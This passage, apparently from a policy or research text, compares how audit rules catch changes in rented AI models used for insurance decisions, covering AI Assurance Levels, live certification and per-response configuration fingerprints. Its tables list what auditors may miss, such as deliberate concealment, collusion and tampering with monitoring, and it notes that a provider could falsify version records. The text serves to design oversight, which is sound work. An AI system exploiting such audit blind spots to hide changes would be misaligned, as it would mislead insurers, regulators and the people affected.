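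A change plan works well for a manufacturer that controls its own model. A manufacturer that rents one can't promise to follow a plan exactly if the provider can change the safety filter overnight. The table shows what each rule does when a company relies on a rented model:

| Rule | Version drift | Product drift | Change in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: yearly audit | The next audit may reveal it, up to a year later | The next audit covers the new model, up to a year later | The next audit may reveal it if it uses recent data |
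| Illinois: yearly audit of the developer | The developer reports it only if it considers the change substantial | The developer publishes a report on the new model | No new report |
| EU AI Act: substantial modification | New assessment only if the company notices the change and it counts as substantial | The same, but the company can learn of it from the provider's website | The company's own monitoring may reveal it |
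| FDA: approved change plan | New submission only if the manufacturer notices the change and the plan does not cover it | New submission unless the plan covers it | The plan alone requires nothing |

### Assurance levels and live certification

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that an audit result should lapse as soon as one of its assumptions no longer holds. One of their reasons is configuration drift, in which the serving pipeline changes but the weights do not. This concept overlaps with Facchini's version drift.

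How well an auditor can detect such changes depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which combine access, time and methods:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What can remain hidden | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
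| AAL-2 | Several months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties, tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware attestation and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

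An AAL-1 result goes out of date quickly and gives little information about the company as a whole. From AAL-2 upward, the auditor also checks that the examined model is the one the company deploys, for example with statistical tests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 feasible, expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested in them soon.

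Under live certification, each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model, and which changes require a new review. When such a change occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until the review is complete. How often the auditor checks each part depends on how fast it changes. The auditor would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it occurs, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically and continuously.

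This would catch more changes than any of the four legal rules, including changes in how people use the system. But it works only if the company reports changes or the auditor's monitoring detects them. Brundage and colleagues list automatic downgrading and extensive monitoring under AAL-3, which they consider very difficult today.

It is also unclear which changes should make a certificate lapse. If a provider changed its serving configuration four times a year and each review took three weeks, a certificate that lapsed at every change would be suspended for 12 weeks a year. At the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, the four reviews would cost $1.2 million. A rule that ignored small changes would be cheaper, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change in behaviour must be to matter. Certification in information security and aviation already depends on continued compliance, but AI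 companies may change their systems far more often.

### A version record in every response

An event-based rule needs a reliable sign that the event has happened. Facchini proposes that each response include the model the customer requested, the model that produced the response, and a fingerprint (a short code that identifies the configuration). The auditor would keep the same information with the audit result, along with the exact prompts and the rules for measuring outcomes. The insurer could then compare the two records for every claim.

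Part of this record already exists. Every response that Facchini logged in 2026 included the name of the model that answered, which always matched the model requested. Such a name can reveal product drift but not version drift. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October, although its elite premium had grown. A fingerprint of the weights, filters and settings would have shown whether Anthropic had changed any of them in between. If Anthropic had changed none of them, the difference would probably have been ordinary variation between runs.

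The record would also help after a disputed decision. If a policyholder sued over a claim the insurer had denied in March, the court could use the record to determine whether the audited configuration had handled the claim. A yearly audit report can't show this. The record would not reveal a change in the population. The provider also writes the record and could falsify it, though attestation would make it more trustworthy.

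Facchini does not estimate the overhead, but the records would need little storage. If each record took 300 bytes, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce about 110 gigabytes a year. The provider would have to calculate a new fingerprint only when the configuration changed, not for each response.

The larger difficulties are deciding what the fingerprint covers and responding when it changes. A fingerprint of every software setting would change often, usually for harmless reasons, while a narrower one would miss changes to the settings it left out. Providers would also have to reveal how often they change their systems, though not what they change.

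A new fingerprint does not show how the model's behaviour has changed, and the old version may no longer be available for comparison. The insurer therefore has to keep the test inputs and the old version's answers from the audit. It can then run the same inputs on the new version and order a full audit only if the answers differ by more than the old version's usually did between runs.
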